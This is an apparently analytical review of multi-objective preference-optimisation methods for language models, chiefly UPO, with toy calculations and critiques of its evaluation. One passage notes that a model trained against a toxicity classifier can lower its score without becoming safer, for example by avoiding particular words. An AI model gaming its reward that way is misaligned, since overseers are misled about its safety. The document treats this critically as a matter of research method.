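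| Weight on users' preference | Preference reward | Designer's score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.787 | 0.107 | 0.433 |
| 0.75 | 0.629 | 0.231 | 0.193 |
| 0.5 | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.081 |
| 0.25 | 0.231 | 0.629 | 0.193 |
| 0 | 0.107 | 0.787 | 0.433 |

A developer could apparently beat the middle row by keeping the two extreme models and tossing a coin to decide which one answers each prompt. This mixture averages 0.447 on both goals, compared with 0.422 for equal weights.

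But the mixture is also further from the reference policy, with a KL divergence of 0.140 against 0.081. Equal weights with β lowered to about 0.35 would give exactly the same policy, so tossing the coin has no advantage over reducing the penalty.

The table therefore compares policies with different divergences. With equal weights, A and C each get a reward of 0.5, so the policy moves less than when one response gets a reward of 1. If every policy had a divergence of 0.081, training on users' preference alone would score 0.530 on that goal and 0.235 on the other. Choosing at random, with equal odds, between that model and the one trained only on the other goal would average 0.382 on each goal, below the 0.422 from equal weights. A developer who allowed the same divergence as in the single-goal policies could reach 0.5 on both goals.

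A weight sweep reported without the KL divergence can make the trade-off look worse than it is. It can also make a method look better when it has only drifted further from the reference policy. Reporting the divergence beside each point would fix this, as would tuning β so that all points have the same divergence.

### What sets the limit

With only A, B and C available, no choice of loss, weights or β can make the two averages sum to more than 1, so the best balanced result is 0.5 on each.

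If we add a fourth response, D, that scores 0.8 on both goals, and the reference policy gives all four responses the same probability, equal weights at β = 0.5 reach 0.587 on both goals. Part of the gain comes from the reference policy, which now averages 0.45 on each goal instead of 0.333. The highest score attainable on both goals at once has also risen, because a policy that always answers D would score 0.8 on each.

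So the available responses matter at least as much as the weights. For a request that is both reasonable and risky, D might be an answer that meets the user's need and leaves out the dangerous part. If the dataset lacks such an answer and the model rarely writes one, a developer would probably gain more from writing or generating better responses than from tuning the weights.

### UPO's weight sweeps

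Badrinath and colleagues trained LLaMA-13B with UPO on a grid of safety and readability weights, with each pair summing to one. They compared the results with two offline reinforcement learning methods, aoPPO and DRO-V. aoPPO is the fixed-data version of PPO with the designer's score added to its reward. DRO-V trains on single scored responses and penalises the squared log-ratio between the policy and the reference policy.

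UPO's curve lay outside those of both rival methods in every plot of readability against safety. The plots covered overall safety and separate categories, such as toxicity, obscenity and threats. The safety figures come from only the most unsafe 10% of the 512 evaluation prompts, or about 51 prompts.

They then added brevity as a third goal and compared UPO with DRO-V by hypervolume. This is the volume of the region that a set of results dominates, measured from a fixed point that represents poor results. UPO's hypervolume was 0.254, 46% higher than DRO-V's 0.174.

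Hypervolume conveniently reduces a frontier to one number, but that number also depends on how many models the researchers trained. In the toy case, measured from a corner at zero on both goals, weights of 1, 0.5 and 0 give an area of 0.256. Adding weights of 0.75 and 0.25 raises it to 0.307, although the method is the same. Badrinath and colleagues also observed that readability and brevity tended to improve together under UPO, so these two goals hardly test how well it handles conflicting goals.

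None of these curves includes users' preferences. The swept weights divide the auxiliary reward among its parts, whereas γ sets the weight of that whole reward relative to the preference loss. The curves are good evidence that UPO handles safety and readability better than the two rival methods, but they don't show how much user satisfaction is lost in pursuing either goal.

The evidence on that is thinner. Badrinath and colleagues varied γ and the temperature α separately, and trained one model on readability alone. The win rates below come from GPT-4's comparisons of each model's responses with the dataset's chosen responses. The violation rate is the share of safety categories in which the model's response was less safe than the chosen one, again on the riskiest tenth of prompts.

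| Setting | Win rate | Safety violations | Readability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default (γ = 0.5, α = 0.5) | 44.4% | 23.8% | 0.51 |
| γ = 0.3 | 43.0% | 20.1% | 0.46 |
| α = 0.85 | 44.8% | 24.1% | 0.46 |
| α = 1 | 43.1% | 23.3% | 0.50 |
| Readability only | 47.1% | not given | about 0.52 |

The margins of error are about 4 points for the win rates, 4 to 5 points for the violations and 0.05 for readability, so these runs show no detectable trend. Badrinath and colleagues count the flat results as an advantage, because training is stable and needs little tuning. But a setting that hardly changes the results is of little use for steering the model. The clearest sign of a trade-off is their remark that equal weights on safety and readability raised GPT-4's rating and made safety worse.

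They also measured how closely each weight correlated with the outcome it should control.

| Method | Safety weight and safety | Readability weight and readability |
|---|---|---|
| UPO | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| aoPPO | 0.53 | −0.24 |
| DRO-V | 0.11 | 0.00 |

UPO is the only one of the three that responds to both weights, though aoPPO does slightly better on safety. Based on the squared correlations, a linear fit on the weights would explain 56% of the variation in readability and 23% of the variation in safety. A designer who raises the safety weight can expect a safer model on average, but any single run may not produce one.

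A high correlation can accompany a small effect. Raising readability from 5% of the auxiliary reward to all of it lowered the average grade level from 7.30 to 6.98, about a third of a school grade. A small effect is to be expected at a temperature as low as 0.5, where even the full weight makes the simplest text count only 1.65 times as much as the hardest.

UPO's weights can also have a different effect from the one the designer intended. In the earlier toy case, the users' reward was 1 for A and the designer's was 2 for C, and UPO with γ = 2 gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.209, 0.139 and 0.652. These probabilities are the exact solution for rewards of 0.41 for A and 1.55 for C. The policy is on the frontier for its KL divergence, but not at the point the designer asked for. With more than three responses, it might not be on the frontier at all.

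### Going "beyond the preference frontier"

The UPO paper's subtitle, "Language Model Alignment Beyond the Preference Frontier", could mean going beyond what losses based only on preferences can reach, which is possible. In the toy case with β = 0.5, such a loss gives B and C the same probability because users like them equally. If A gets 0.422, B and C get 0.289 each. Training on both goals with equal weights gives A and C 0.422 each.

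UPO had a similar result on LLaMA-13B. Its answers were safer and easier to read than those from KTO, the method it builds on, with no measurable loss in the overall rating GPT-4 gave them.

The phrase could also mean passing the Pareto frontier itself, for a given model, set of responses and set of goals. That is impossible by definition, because the frontier consists of the best results attainable under those conditions. When a new method's results lie outside an older method's curve, either that curve was not the frontier or the conditions have changed, for example through a larger model, better responses or a greater KL divergence.

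If a new model improves on every goal at once, the earlier model was inside the frontier, but the goals may still conflict. Published curves are lower bounds on what is possible, and nobody knows how far the true frontier for LLaMA-13B lies beyond UPO's.

### Thresholds instead of weights

Weights are hard to choose partly because they have no obvious meaning. Few people could say in advance what a model with weights of 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.4 on safety would do. A minimum standard is often easier to state. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, propose a method called MOPO that maximises one primary goal and sets minimum levels for the others:

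$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\big[p(y\succ y'|x)\big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[q(y\succ y'|x)\big]\ge b$$

Here p is the chance that the policy's response beats one from the dataset on the primary goal, q is the same chance for a secondary goal, and b is the threshold. As in IPO, the policy maximises a probability of winning, so there is no need for a reward model. The solution has a familiar form:

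$$\pi(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[p(y\succ y'|x)+\lambda\,q(y\succ y'|x)\big]\Big)$$

For any fixed λ, this is again a weighted sum, but here training sets the weight. It raises λ while the secondary goal is below its threshold and lowers λ when the goal is above it. In the toy case, if the designer keeps the full preference reward and β = 0.5 and requires an average score of at least 0.4, λ settles at 0.86. The results are then 0.528 for users and 0.400 for the designer.

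MOPO trains the language model by maximizing a weighted likelihood of the dataset's responses, and UPO's extra term has the same form. MOPO puts both goals into the exponent of the weight, so their factors multiply as they do in the joint optimum, whereas UPO adds two separate losses. Both methods can directly increase the probability only of responses that are already in the data.

Estimates from limited data can make a policy appear to meet a threshold when it does not. Agnihotri and colleagues therefore want to apply the threshold to a pessimistic estimate of q, which they get by reweighting the data against the policy. Their derivation of this lower bound is sound, but the practical loss in the main text has the opposite sign inside an exponential, possibly just because of a misprint. As printed, the loss gives an optimistic estimate, which would make the threshold easier to meet.

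A bigger concern is that the practical algorithm regularly resets the threshold b to a fraction of what a recent version of the policy achieved. If that fraction is 0.9, each reset permits a loss of 10%, and ten in a row could permit a loss of 65%. The reference policy also moves during training, so the penalty doesn't hold the model near its starting point. A designer with a firm safety requirement would need to keep b fixed and check the result.

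In a test with three responses, MOPO gave equal probability to the two undominated ones. The third was worse than both on each goal. Agnihotri and colleagues then trained five language models on four pairs of goals. PARM, a method that trains one reward model to guide generation for any weighting, did at least as well as the main version of MOPO on both goals in three of the 20 combinations of model and goal pair. MOPO was usually ahead in the others.

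The next table shows their test with three goals on Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model. The scores come from reward models, on a normalised scale.

| Training | Helpful | Humorous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF on helpfulness only | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 |
| RLHF on humour only | −0.81 | 0.53 | −0.40 |
| RLHF on harmlessness only | −0.79 | −0.92 | 0.42 |
| MODPO | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.08 |
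| PARM | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Training on only one of helpfulness, harmlessness and humor greatly worsens the other two. MOPO and PARM both avoid this. PARM does better on harmlessness, while MOPO does better on helpfulness and humor, so neither dominates the other.

In another test, the thresholds were limits on response length, and the average length stayed within the limits each time. The constraint applies only to averages, so individual answers can still be too long. This makes it insufficient for a goal that every answer must meet, such as never giving instructions for a weapon.

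### Adjusting gradients that conflict

RACO, Chen and colleagues' method with a separate DPO loss for each goal, keeps the weights but changes the direction of each training step. Suppose the gradients of two losses, g₁ and g₂, have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart, and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. An ordinary step follows the weighted gradient g₀ = 0.8g₁ + 0.2g₂. Per unit of step size, it lowers the first loss by 0.70 and raises the second by 0.20.

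RACO adds a correction of limited length:

$$G=g_0+c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{G_p}{\|G_p\|},\qquad G_p=p_1g_1+p_2g_2$$

It chooses p₁ and p₂, which sum to one, to maximize the smaller of the two goals' gains from the step. In the example with c = 0.4, the whole correction goes to the second goal. The step then improves the first loss by 0.56 and the second by 0.09.

This could favour a goal that the designer considers minor, so Chen and colleagues clip each p to the designer's weight for that goal. A correction of (0.3, 0.7) becomes (0.3, 0.2), which reduces the second goal's share from 70% to 40%. But the formula rescales the correction after clipping, so the clip has no effect when the correction lies entirely on one goal. For example, (0, 1) becomes (0, 0.2) and is then scaled back to its full length.

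Chen and colleagues prove that training converges to a Pareto-critical point, where no small change improves every loss at once. Every Pareto-optimal point is Pareto critical, but a Pareto-critical point may not be Pareto optimal. They also prove that the same point is stationary for the ordinary weighted loss, so there is no reason from the theorem to expect a better final trade-off than the weighted sum would give. In a problem with one minimum, such as the toy case, both methods would reach the same point. Any advantage has to come from reaching a different stationary point or from stopping before convergence.

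RACO does seem to have an advantage in practice. On Reddit summaries, Chen and colleagues compared it with plain loss weighting and with AMoPO, another offline method that combines the losses. When quality had a weight of 0.8, all three methods improved quality on Llama 3.1 8B, but only RACO also made the model favour shorter summaries. Across five weightings, RACO's frontier was the outermost for both models tested.

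The safety results were more mixed. GPT-5.1 compared RACO's answers with the two rivals' for four models and three weightings, giving priority to harmlessness. RACO's win rates ranged from 43% to 79%. Six of the 24 were below 50%, all when helpfulness had a weight of 0.5 or less. The percentages all fit a sample of 166 judgements per comparison, which would give a margin of error of about 7.6 points, so none of the six is a clear defeat. Chen and colleagues explain that their method gives up a little harmlessness for a larger gain in helpfulness, which this judge would not reward.

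### One model for many weights

A sweep over five weights normally means training five models. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, instead train one model that reads the weights in its prompt. Each step of their method, MO-ODPO, works as follows:

1. The algorithm draws a random set of weights and writes it at the start of the prompt, for example 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness.
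2. The model generates two responses.
3. A reward model for each goal scores both responses, without seeing the weights.
4. The response with the higher weighted total becomes the chosen one, and the model takes a DPO step on the pair.

After training, a user or developer can change the balance by editing the numbers in the prompt.

Gupta and colleagues tested MO-ODPO on Anthropic's dialogue data and on Reddit summaries, using two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model and eleven weightings. Its frontier dominated those of all the other methods except one, which trains a separate model for each goal with online DPO and averages their parameters. The single-goal models scored higher on their own goals, but the averaged models balanced the goals less well than MO-ODPO. The researchers also had Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare the answers, counting a win only when a model was better on one goal and no worse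 on the other. MO-ODPO's win rates were 3% to 15% higher than those of the other methods.

The toy case shows why averaging specialists works well. Averaging the log-probabilities of the two extreme policies, then rescaling, gives exactly the equal-weights policy, with 0.422 on each goal. This is because log-probabilities in the exact solution rise in proportion to the reward. Averaging the parameters of a neural network only approximates this result.

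Steering by prompt is sensitive to how the weights are drawn during training. When Gupta and colleagues drew mostly extreme weights on the dialogue data, the model learned to be either helpful or harmless but not both. When they drew mostly balanced weights on summaries, the model gave nearly the same kind of answer whatever the prompt requested. They avoided both failures by tuning the distribution of weights for each task.

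The labels may contribute to the problem because, as with relabelled pairs, they discard the size of the difference between the totals. If A and C are the only good responses, A wins every comparison with C whether the weight on users' preference is 0.6 or 0.9, so DPO would eventually produce only A in both cases. Real prompts usually have many intermediate answers, so the best answer can change gradually with the weights. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the weights guide the outcome but don't guarantee it.

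They also gave the methods the same KL coefficient of 0.01, but the toy sweep shows that models trained with the same coefficient can end up at different distances from their starting point.

*Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* instead presents MAHALO, a method that adds a small output layer for each goal to a shared model and lets users set the weights of these layers when they generate text. MAHALO also trains models to evaluate each step of an answer and uses them to guide generation. In tests on mathematics, human preferences and tutoring, goals with checkable answers gained most from this guidance, while subjective goals gained from training on several goals together.

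### Putting rewards on a common scale

When a developer adds scores with different ranges, the one that varies most dominates the total, as it does in difference matching. Standard GRPO doesn't correct this, because it subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation only after the scores are added.

*RenoLayout* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a system that designs home renovations, avoids this with a variant called GDPO, which normalises each reward within the group and then adds the results. The table compares normalising first with adding first for four responses to one prompt, with equal weights.

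| Response | Preference reward | Safety score | Advantage, adding first | Advantage, normalising first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 1.29 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.59 | 1.45 |
| 3 | −2 | 0 | −0.59 | −1.45 |
| 4 | −6 | 1 | −1.29 | −0.34 |

Adding before normalising makes the popular but unsafe response 1 the best of the group, and safety hardly affects the result. Normalising before adding favours response 2, which is safe and fairly popular.

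Adding the rewards before normalizing them can also hide how many goals a response meets. If one of two responses meets no goal and the other meets one, their advantages are −1 and 1. They are still −1 and 1 if the better response meets two goals. With GDPO, which normalizes each reward before adding, the advantages in this second case would be −2 and 2.

However, normalising discards the size of the differences between scores. If three responses have a safety score of 0.999 and the fourth has 1.000, GDPO treats that gap the same as one between 0 and 1. For a goal such as toxicity, where nearly all responses are safe, much of the training signal could be noise from the classifier. A developer could limit this by rounding the scores or by ignoring groups in which they barely differ.

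RenoLayout trains with DPO on fixed pairs and then with GDPO on fresh designs. The finished system made 91.6% of the requested design changes and passed on the first attempt 61% of the time. These figures measure the whole pipeline, including a large amount of specialised pretraining, so they are weak evidence of GDPO's own effect.

In *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) add the scores first, giving equal weight to politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety. They trained Qwen 2.5 models on prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. For the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, safety rose from 0.42 to 0.70 and the other three scores rose by between 0.04 and 0.13. All four scores lie between 0 and 1, so differences in scale were less of a problem than in the table above.

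The same reward model supplied the training signal and scored the results, and training had no KL penalty. Every score improved, so the starting model was well inside the frontier as measured by this reward model. Results from a single set of weights can't show how much improving one of the four goals would worsen the others closer to the frontier.

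## Judging whether the combined training worked

A test of a combined method has to show that people still like the model's answers and that the answers meet the designer's goals better than before. *Hybrid Preference Optimization* (Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu, 2024), the first version of the UPO paper, tested both on five models. The later version added comparisons with four rival methods that also train on the designer's score.

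The models were Pythia with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion. The training data combined Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues, OpenAssistant conversations and SHP, a set of preferences taken from Reddit. For each of 512 evaluation prompts, GPT-4 Turbo compared the model's answer with the dataset's chosen response, presented in random order. It was instructed to pick the one that was safer and more helpful without being needlessly long.

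The table shows averages over the five models. As before, a violation is a harm category in which, on the riskiest tenth of prompts, the model's answer was less safe than the chosen response.

| Training | Uses the designer's score | Win rate | Violations | Grade level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only (starting model) | No | 29.4% | 36.2% | 7.6 |
| UPO | Yes | 32.3% | 28.2% | 7.5 |
| DRO-V | Yes | 29.6% | 39.2% | 7.7 |
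| aoPPO | Yes | 29.4% | 37.1% | 8.3 |
| MODPO | Yes | 22.1% | 46.8% | 8.7 |
| A-LOL | Yes | 10.9% | 67.7% | 9.2 |
| Offline PPO | No | 31.7% | 36.6% | 8.1 |
| Conditional fine-tuning | No | 29.8% | 36.6% | 8.0 |
| DPO | No | 22.4% | 50.2% | 8.7 |
| KTO | No | 20.2% | 45.7% | 9.1 |

A-LOL is an offline reinforcement learning method that weights each response by its advantage and a clipped probability ratio. Conditional fine-tuning marks each training response as good or bad, then prompts the model for a good response at test time.

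DPO and KTO, which train only on users' preferences, made the models less safe. UPO, which builds on KTO, improved on it in every column and made the models safer than they were at the start.

The drop in safety after DPO and KTO training is weaker evidence of a conflict between users' preferences and safety than it looks. If the two goals conflicted, win rate should have risen as safety fell, but both fell. Offline PPO used the same preference labels and left safety roughly unchanged, so the labels alone can't explain the drop. Something about how DPO and KTO trained these models probably explains it.

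The win rate is also a poor measure of how much helpfulness users lose when a model becomes safer, because GPT-4's judging instructions include safety. A model that became safer but less helpful could keep the same win rate.

### How big the lead is

UPO leads plain fine-tuning by 2.9 points and offline PPO by 0.6 points. With 512 prompts and five models, the margin of error on such differences is about 2.5 points, so the lead over plain fine-tuning is just large enough to detect, while the lead over offline PPO is too small.

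In the first version of the paper, UPO's win rate on LLaMA-7B was 41.5% and its average was 31.6%, slightly below offline PPO's. The later version reports 44.8% for LLaMA-7B, but every other win rate that appears in both versions is unchanged. The 3.3-point change is within the margin of error for one model, but it moves UPO from second place to first and makes its lead over fine-tuning larger than the margin of error. The published margins reflect only the choice of prompts, not the variation between training runs, which could easily be as large.

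The safety results show a wider gap but rest on fewer prompts. The published margins of error correspond to about 380 independent judgements per model, but the riskiest tenth contains only about 51 prompts. Badrinath and colleagues seem to have counted each harm category on each prompt separately. These judgements are not independent, because an insulting answer is often toxic and obscene too. If each prompt counted only once, the margin of error on a difference between two averages would be about 8 points. UPO's 17.5-point advantage over KTO would still be well above that margin, but its 8-point advantage over the starting model would be borderline.

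The appendix gives violation rates across all 512 prompts of 2.2% for UPO, 2.7% for the starting model, 3.3% for KTO and 3.5% for DPO. These rates can't be based on the same definition of a violation as the 28.2% figure, because 28.2% on a tenth of the prompts would mean at least 2.8% overall. UPO still has the lowest rate, which is mildly reassuring.

On LLaMA-7B, the researchers also used a stricter count, which included only answers whose harm score exceeded the chosen response's by at least 0.1, instead of the usual 0.001. By this count, UPO had 57% fewer toxicity violations than offline PPO and 64% fewer than DPO on the riskiest fifth of prompts. This is stronger evidence of an improvement because the stricter count excludes tiny differences in the classifier's output.

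### Long answers and the judge's instructions

Most of UPO's lead over KTO comes from the Pythia models, where KTO did extremely badly.

| Training | Average win rate, LLaMA | Average win rate, Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.9% | 22.1% |
| UPO | 44.6% | 24.1% |
| Offline PPO | 44.4% | 22.8% |
| DPO | 37.6% | 12.3% |
| KTO | 39.7% | 7.4% |

UPO beats KTO by about 17 points on Pythia and 5 on LLaMA. KTO's overlong answers are a likely reason. On Pythia 6.9B, about half the answers from DPO and KTO were 5 to 100 times as long as the chosen response, and a judge told to penalise needless length will mark them down whatever their content.

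Badrinath and colleagues reply that the loss and gradients looked normal during these runs, and that the problem may be specific to Pythia, since Ethayarajh and colleagues did not see it with Llama 3. But Badrinath and colleagues also report that DPO's answers on LLaMA-13B averaged more than three times the length of the chosen responses. The likelihood underdetermination that Guo and colleagues describe is a plausible cause, and a likelihood term like UPO's would help against it even if the designer had no goals to optimize for.

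The choice of instructions can reverse the ranking. The researchers repeated the comparison on LLaMA-13B with AlpacaEval's evaluation framework, which does not ask for concise answers.

| Training | Win rate, the paper's instructions | Win rate, AlpacaEval framework |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.1% | 58.1% |
| UPO built on DPO | 45.1% | 48.9% |
| UPO built on KTO | 44.4% | 38.8% |
| DRO-V | 43.9% | 38.3% |

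DPO goes from last to first. Across models, the correlation between average answer length and AlpacaEval win rate was 0.90, and Badrinath and colleagues conclude, very likely correctly, that this framework favours long answers. But their own instructions favour short ones, so neither column shows clearly whether UPO's answers are better, apart from being shorter.

Length-adjusted win rates would help show whether the combined training worked. *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor* (2025) reports them for newer models, including Llama 3, and finds that every offline preference method it tested beat the fine-tuned baseline. DPO therefore doesn't always do worse than the starting model, although it did in the UPO experiments. A method that corrects this drop may help less on a newer model.

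### One classifier as both reward and test

The toxicity classifier that supplied the safety part of UPO's reward was also used to measure the results. A model can learn to lower a classifier's score in ways that don't make its answers safer, for example by avoiding particular words.

Badrinath and colleagues defend evaluating with the classifier used in training as the most direct check of whether training optimised its objective, and note that another classifier might disagree with the first for unrelated reasons. This defence is fair, but it only covers the narrow question of whether the objective was optimised. The comparison with MODPO, aoPPO, DRO-V and A-LOL is reasonably even, since all four trained on the same score, but the comparison with DPO and KTO is uneven because neither had access to it.

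The classifier also detects only abusive or explicit language, while most people mean more than that by safety. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to break a Ferris wheel so that everyone falls off. The models trained with KTO and DPO both offered methods, in polite prose with no insults or obscenity. The UPO model asked whether the question was a joke. Most readers would call the UPO answer safer, but a toxicity score could miss most of the difference. The offline PPO model, which was trained without a safety reward, also declined and asked whether the user was planning an attack.

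Another problem with comparing each answer to the chosen response is that some chosen responses are bad. When a user asked for help finding a terrorist forum, the chosen response offered links to several. A model that did the same would be counted as having no violation on that prompt, so the measure needs to be reported alongside an absolute violation rate, which doesn't depend on the chosen responses.

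### Did the reward cause the improvement?

UPO adds both fine-tuning and the designer's score to KTO. Because the weights calculated earlier are mostly close to one, the fine-tuning may account for much of any improvement over KTO. A run with the same likelihood term and equal weights would separate the two effects, but neither the paper nor its appendix includes one.

The closest thing to a control with equal weights is the random-reward run mentioned earlier, which drew its scores from between 0 and 1. At the temperature in the code, and with an expected reward of 0.5, the weights in that run range only from 0.78 to 1.28 and don't depend on the responses' content. Over thousands of examples, this should have almost the same effect as equal weights. The model won 47.4% of comparisons, against 44.4% for ordinary UPO on LLaMA-13B, so the reward contributed nothing detectable to the win rate.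 Badrinath and colleagues left out safety and readability because this model had no real auxiliary goals, but running the classifier on its 512 answers would have supplied most of the missing control with little extra work.

The other LLaMA-13B runs offer some clues. In the table, a higher readability score means simpler text.

| Training | Added to the base method | Win rate | Violations | Readability |
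|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 41.4% | 34.9% | 0.48 |
| DPO | | 36.1% | 50.2% | 0.29 |
| MODPO | Reward, as a margin | 38.8% | 46.8% | 0.29 |
| DPO with the reward in the prompt | Reward | 39.4% | 51.5% | 0.28 |
| UPO built on DPO | Reward and fine-tuning | 45.1% | 27.0% | 0.43 |
| KTO | | 41.8% | 44.7% | 0.25 |
| UPO built on KTO | Reward and fine-tuning | 44.4% | 23.8% | 0.51 |
| Offline PPO | | 47.3% | 30.1% | 0.39 |
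| aoPPO | Reward | 44.1% | 28.0% | 0.47 |

The fourth row comes from a variant in which each training prompt stated the score of its response and each test prompt asked for a score of 1.0. The DPO version of UPO shows that the method doesn't depend on KTO. It does slightly worse than the KTO version, and Badrinath and colleagues suspect this is because paired responses make the examples in a batch less independent.

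Safety barely changed whenever the researchers added the reward without a fine-tuning term, but it improved a great deal in the two cases where they added both. The fine-tuning may explain the difference, but Badrinath and colleagues prefer the explanation that margins and prompts work poorly with rare unsafe responses and contrary labels.

The readability results fit the first interpretation fairly well, since UPO's scores of 0.43 and 0.51 are close to the starting model's 0.48. The readability gain from offline PPO to aoPPO suggests that a reward can have some effect, but the average across all five models barely changes (0.40 to 0.41).

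The safety results are harder to attribute to plain fine-tuning on the same kind of data. Both versions of UPO ended well below the starting model's rate of 34.9%, while conditional fine-tuning, which also trains on chosen and rejected responses, had a rate of 32.2% on this model and 36.6% on average.

If the reward caused the drop in violations, stronger weights should produce a bigger drop. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1 lowers the weight on the toxic response in the earlier example from 0.66 to 0.44, yet the tuning runs described earlier showed no detectable change in violations. Their margins of error are wide enough to hide a moderate effect, and the weight sweeps did show some correlation with safety. The reward probably helps safety somewhat, but these runs don't establish how much of the 8-point average improvement is due to it.

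A fine-tuning term without a reward is a serious competitor. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) includes one such method, reasoning preference optimisation, among its baselines. Pang and colleagues proposed this method in 2024. It adds a length-normalised likelihood term to DPO. UPO's code also normalises for length. The main differences are that UPO also trains on rejected responses and varies the weights.

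Studies in this field often lack controls. *RainbowPO*, a framework that sorts the components of DPO variants into seven groups, states in its abstract that fair comparisons are scarce and that it is hard to tell which components help. The UPO experiments do not include a controlled comparison like the one Sun and colleagues ran.

It is also unclear how much the preference loss contributes. The researchers predict that if the likelihood term dominated completely, the model would behave like a fine-tuned one, but they call this scenario unrealistic and don't test it. A model trained only on the reward-weighted likelihood might do nearly as well as UPO. If so, a developer could leave out KTO and its reference model.

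### The choice of models and rivals

Badrinath and colleagues chose Pythia and LLaMA, both from 2023, because the makers of newer models, such as Gemma and Llama 3, had already put a lot of work into safety, which would leave less for UPO to improve.

This argument has some merit, since a test needs room for improvement. But a developer in 2026 will start from a newer model and needs to know whether UPO improves it. The researchers could have kept the old models for the safety tests and used a newer one for readability, since safety training does not determine how readable a model's answers are. They could also have chosen a goal that newer models still fail to meet.

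Badrinath and colleagues also left out on-policy methods, mainly because of the compute they require, as discussed earlier. They also argue that offline methods such as MODPO can serve as a rough stand-in for on-policy RLHF because earlier studies had compared the two. But Zhou and colleagues found MODPO competitive with reinforcement learning, whereas here it won only 22.1% of comparisons and made the models less safe than they were at the start. Badrinath and colleagues attribute the difference to Zhou and colleagues' use of reward models trained on expert annotations. Even if they are right, MODPO's poor results here are weak evidence of how RLHF would have performed.

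An on-policy method for comparison can be simple. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) samples two responses per prompt and scores both on every goal, much as MO-ODPO does, but picks a preferred response for each goal separately. Training this way with UPO's toxicity and readability scores would show how much the designer loses by using a fixed dataset.

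With the offline methods aoPPO and A-LOL, the loss occasionally exploded or became undefined, often when the weight on safety exceeded the weight on readability. The default weights strongly favour safety, so the main comparison used weights that tend to make these two methods unstable. The researchers did some tuning for A-LOL and reused Ethayarajh and colleagues' settings for aoPPO, after other settings proved unstable. The instability supports the claim that UPO is easier to train, but it also means that aoPPO and A-LOL might perform much better with weights that favour safety less strongly.

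Gradient size is a poor guide to which method will fail. The evidence that DRO-V is unstable is mostly its large gradients, which averaged 268 on LLaMA-13B and 2,037 on Pythia 6.9B, while UPO's largest was about 20. In one test, removing DRO-V's penalty for leaving the reference policy cut the average from 257 to 21, which identifies the penalty as the source. DRO-V still came close to UPO in win rate, and aoPPO's loss sometimes exploded even though its largest gradients were only about 5. Every run also limited the effect of large gradients by clipping them at 10 and using RMSprop, an optimiser that rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients.

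### Training cost and tuning

UPO's best-supported advantage is that it adds little computing time. On LLaMA-13B, the extra loss terms took 0.00015 seconds per example, on top of 0.18 seconds for the language model. The corresponding figure for aoPPO was 0.28 seconds, because it needs another forward pass. UPO used 34.1 gigabytes of memory per GPU, between aoPPO's 30.8 and DRO-V's 38.8. These timings cover the likelihood and value losses but not scoring the training responses, though scoring them with a small classifier adds little time.

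Choosing the weights can take far more time than computing the extra loss terms. Badrinath and colleagues say in their limitations section that developers may have to experiment with the weights to get acceptable results on every goal, and that this can raise costs. In the abstract of the journal version, they say that UPO needs no hyperparameter tuning, and no setting they tried did make training diverge. At about a day per LLaMA-13B run, trying five sets of weights takes about five days. A developer who gets a good model on the first attempt avoids the other four runs, but the flat results in the paper's tuning tests don't make this likely for someone who needs a particular balance.

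### Tests by other researchers

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of UPO. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites it under its original name, Hybrid Preference Optimization, but does not appear to test it. Another method from 2024 has almost the same name, which makes later tests harder to trace.

Later comparisons of multi-objective methods have used other baselines. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), for example, compares MOPO with MODPO, PARM, Rewards-in-Context (which puts the desired scores in the prompt), and DPO trained only on responses that both reward models prefer. It leaves out UPO, although MOPO's weighted likelihood makes UPO a natural comparison. The evidence for UPO therefore comes from one team's experiments with five old models.

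### What a better test would measure

Five runs from the same starting model, on the same data, would answer most of the questions above:

1. The starting model with no further training.
2. The preference loss alone.
3. The preference loss plus a likelihood term with equal weights, scaled to match the average weight in run 4.
4. The preference loss plus the reward-weighted likelihood, which is UPO.
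5. The reward-weighted likelihood alone.

The difference between runs 2 and 3 is the effect of added fine-tuning, the difference between runs 3 and 4 is the effect of the designer's score, and the difference between runs 4 and 5 is the effect of the preference loss. Each run needs several random seeds, since a lead of two or three points could be due to chance. An on-policy method with the same total compute would be a useful sixth run.

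For each model, the researchers would then report:

- **Helpfulness on its own.** People, or a judge told to ignore safety, would compare the answers, with an adjustment for length. Only then can a loss of helpfulness show up as the price of safety.
- **Safety by a measure that training did not use.** This should include dangerous instructions as well as abusive language, with absolute rates, and it should count refusals of harmless requests.
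- **Reading difficulty for actual readers.** Comprehension questions for schoolchildren would reveal whether a lower grade level makes a text easier to understand.
- **Answer length and KL divergence from the starting model.** Both can change a win rate without any improvement in what the designer cares about.
- **The full cost.** This includes scoring the data and every run spent on choosing weights.

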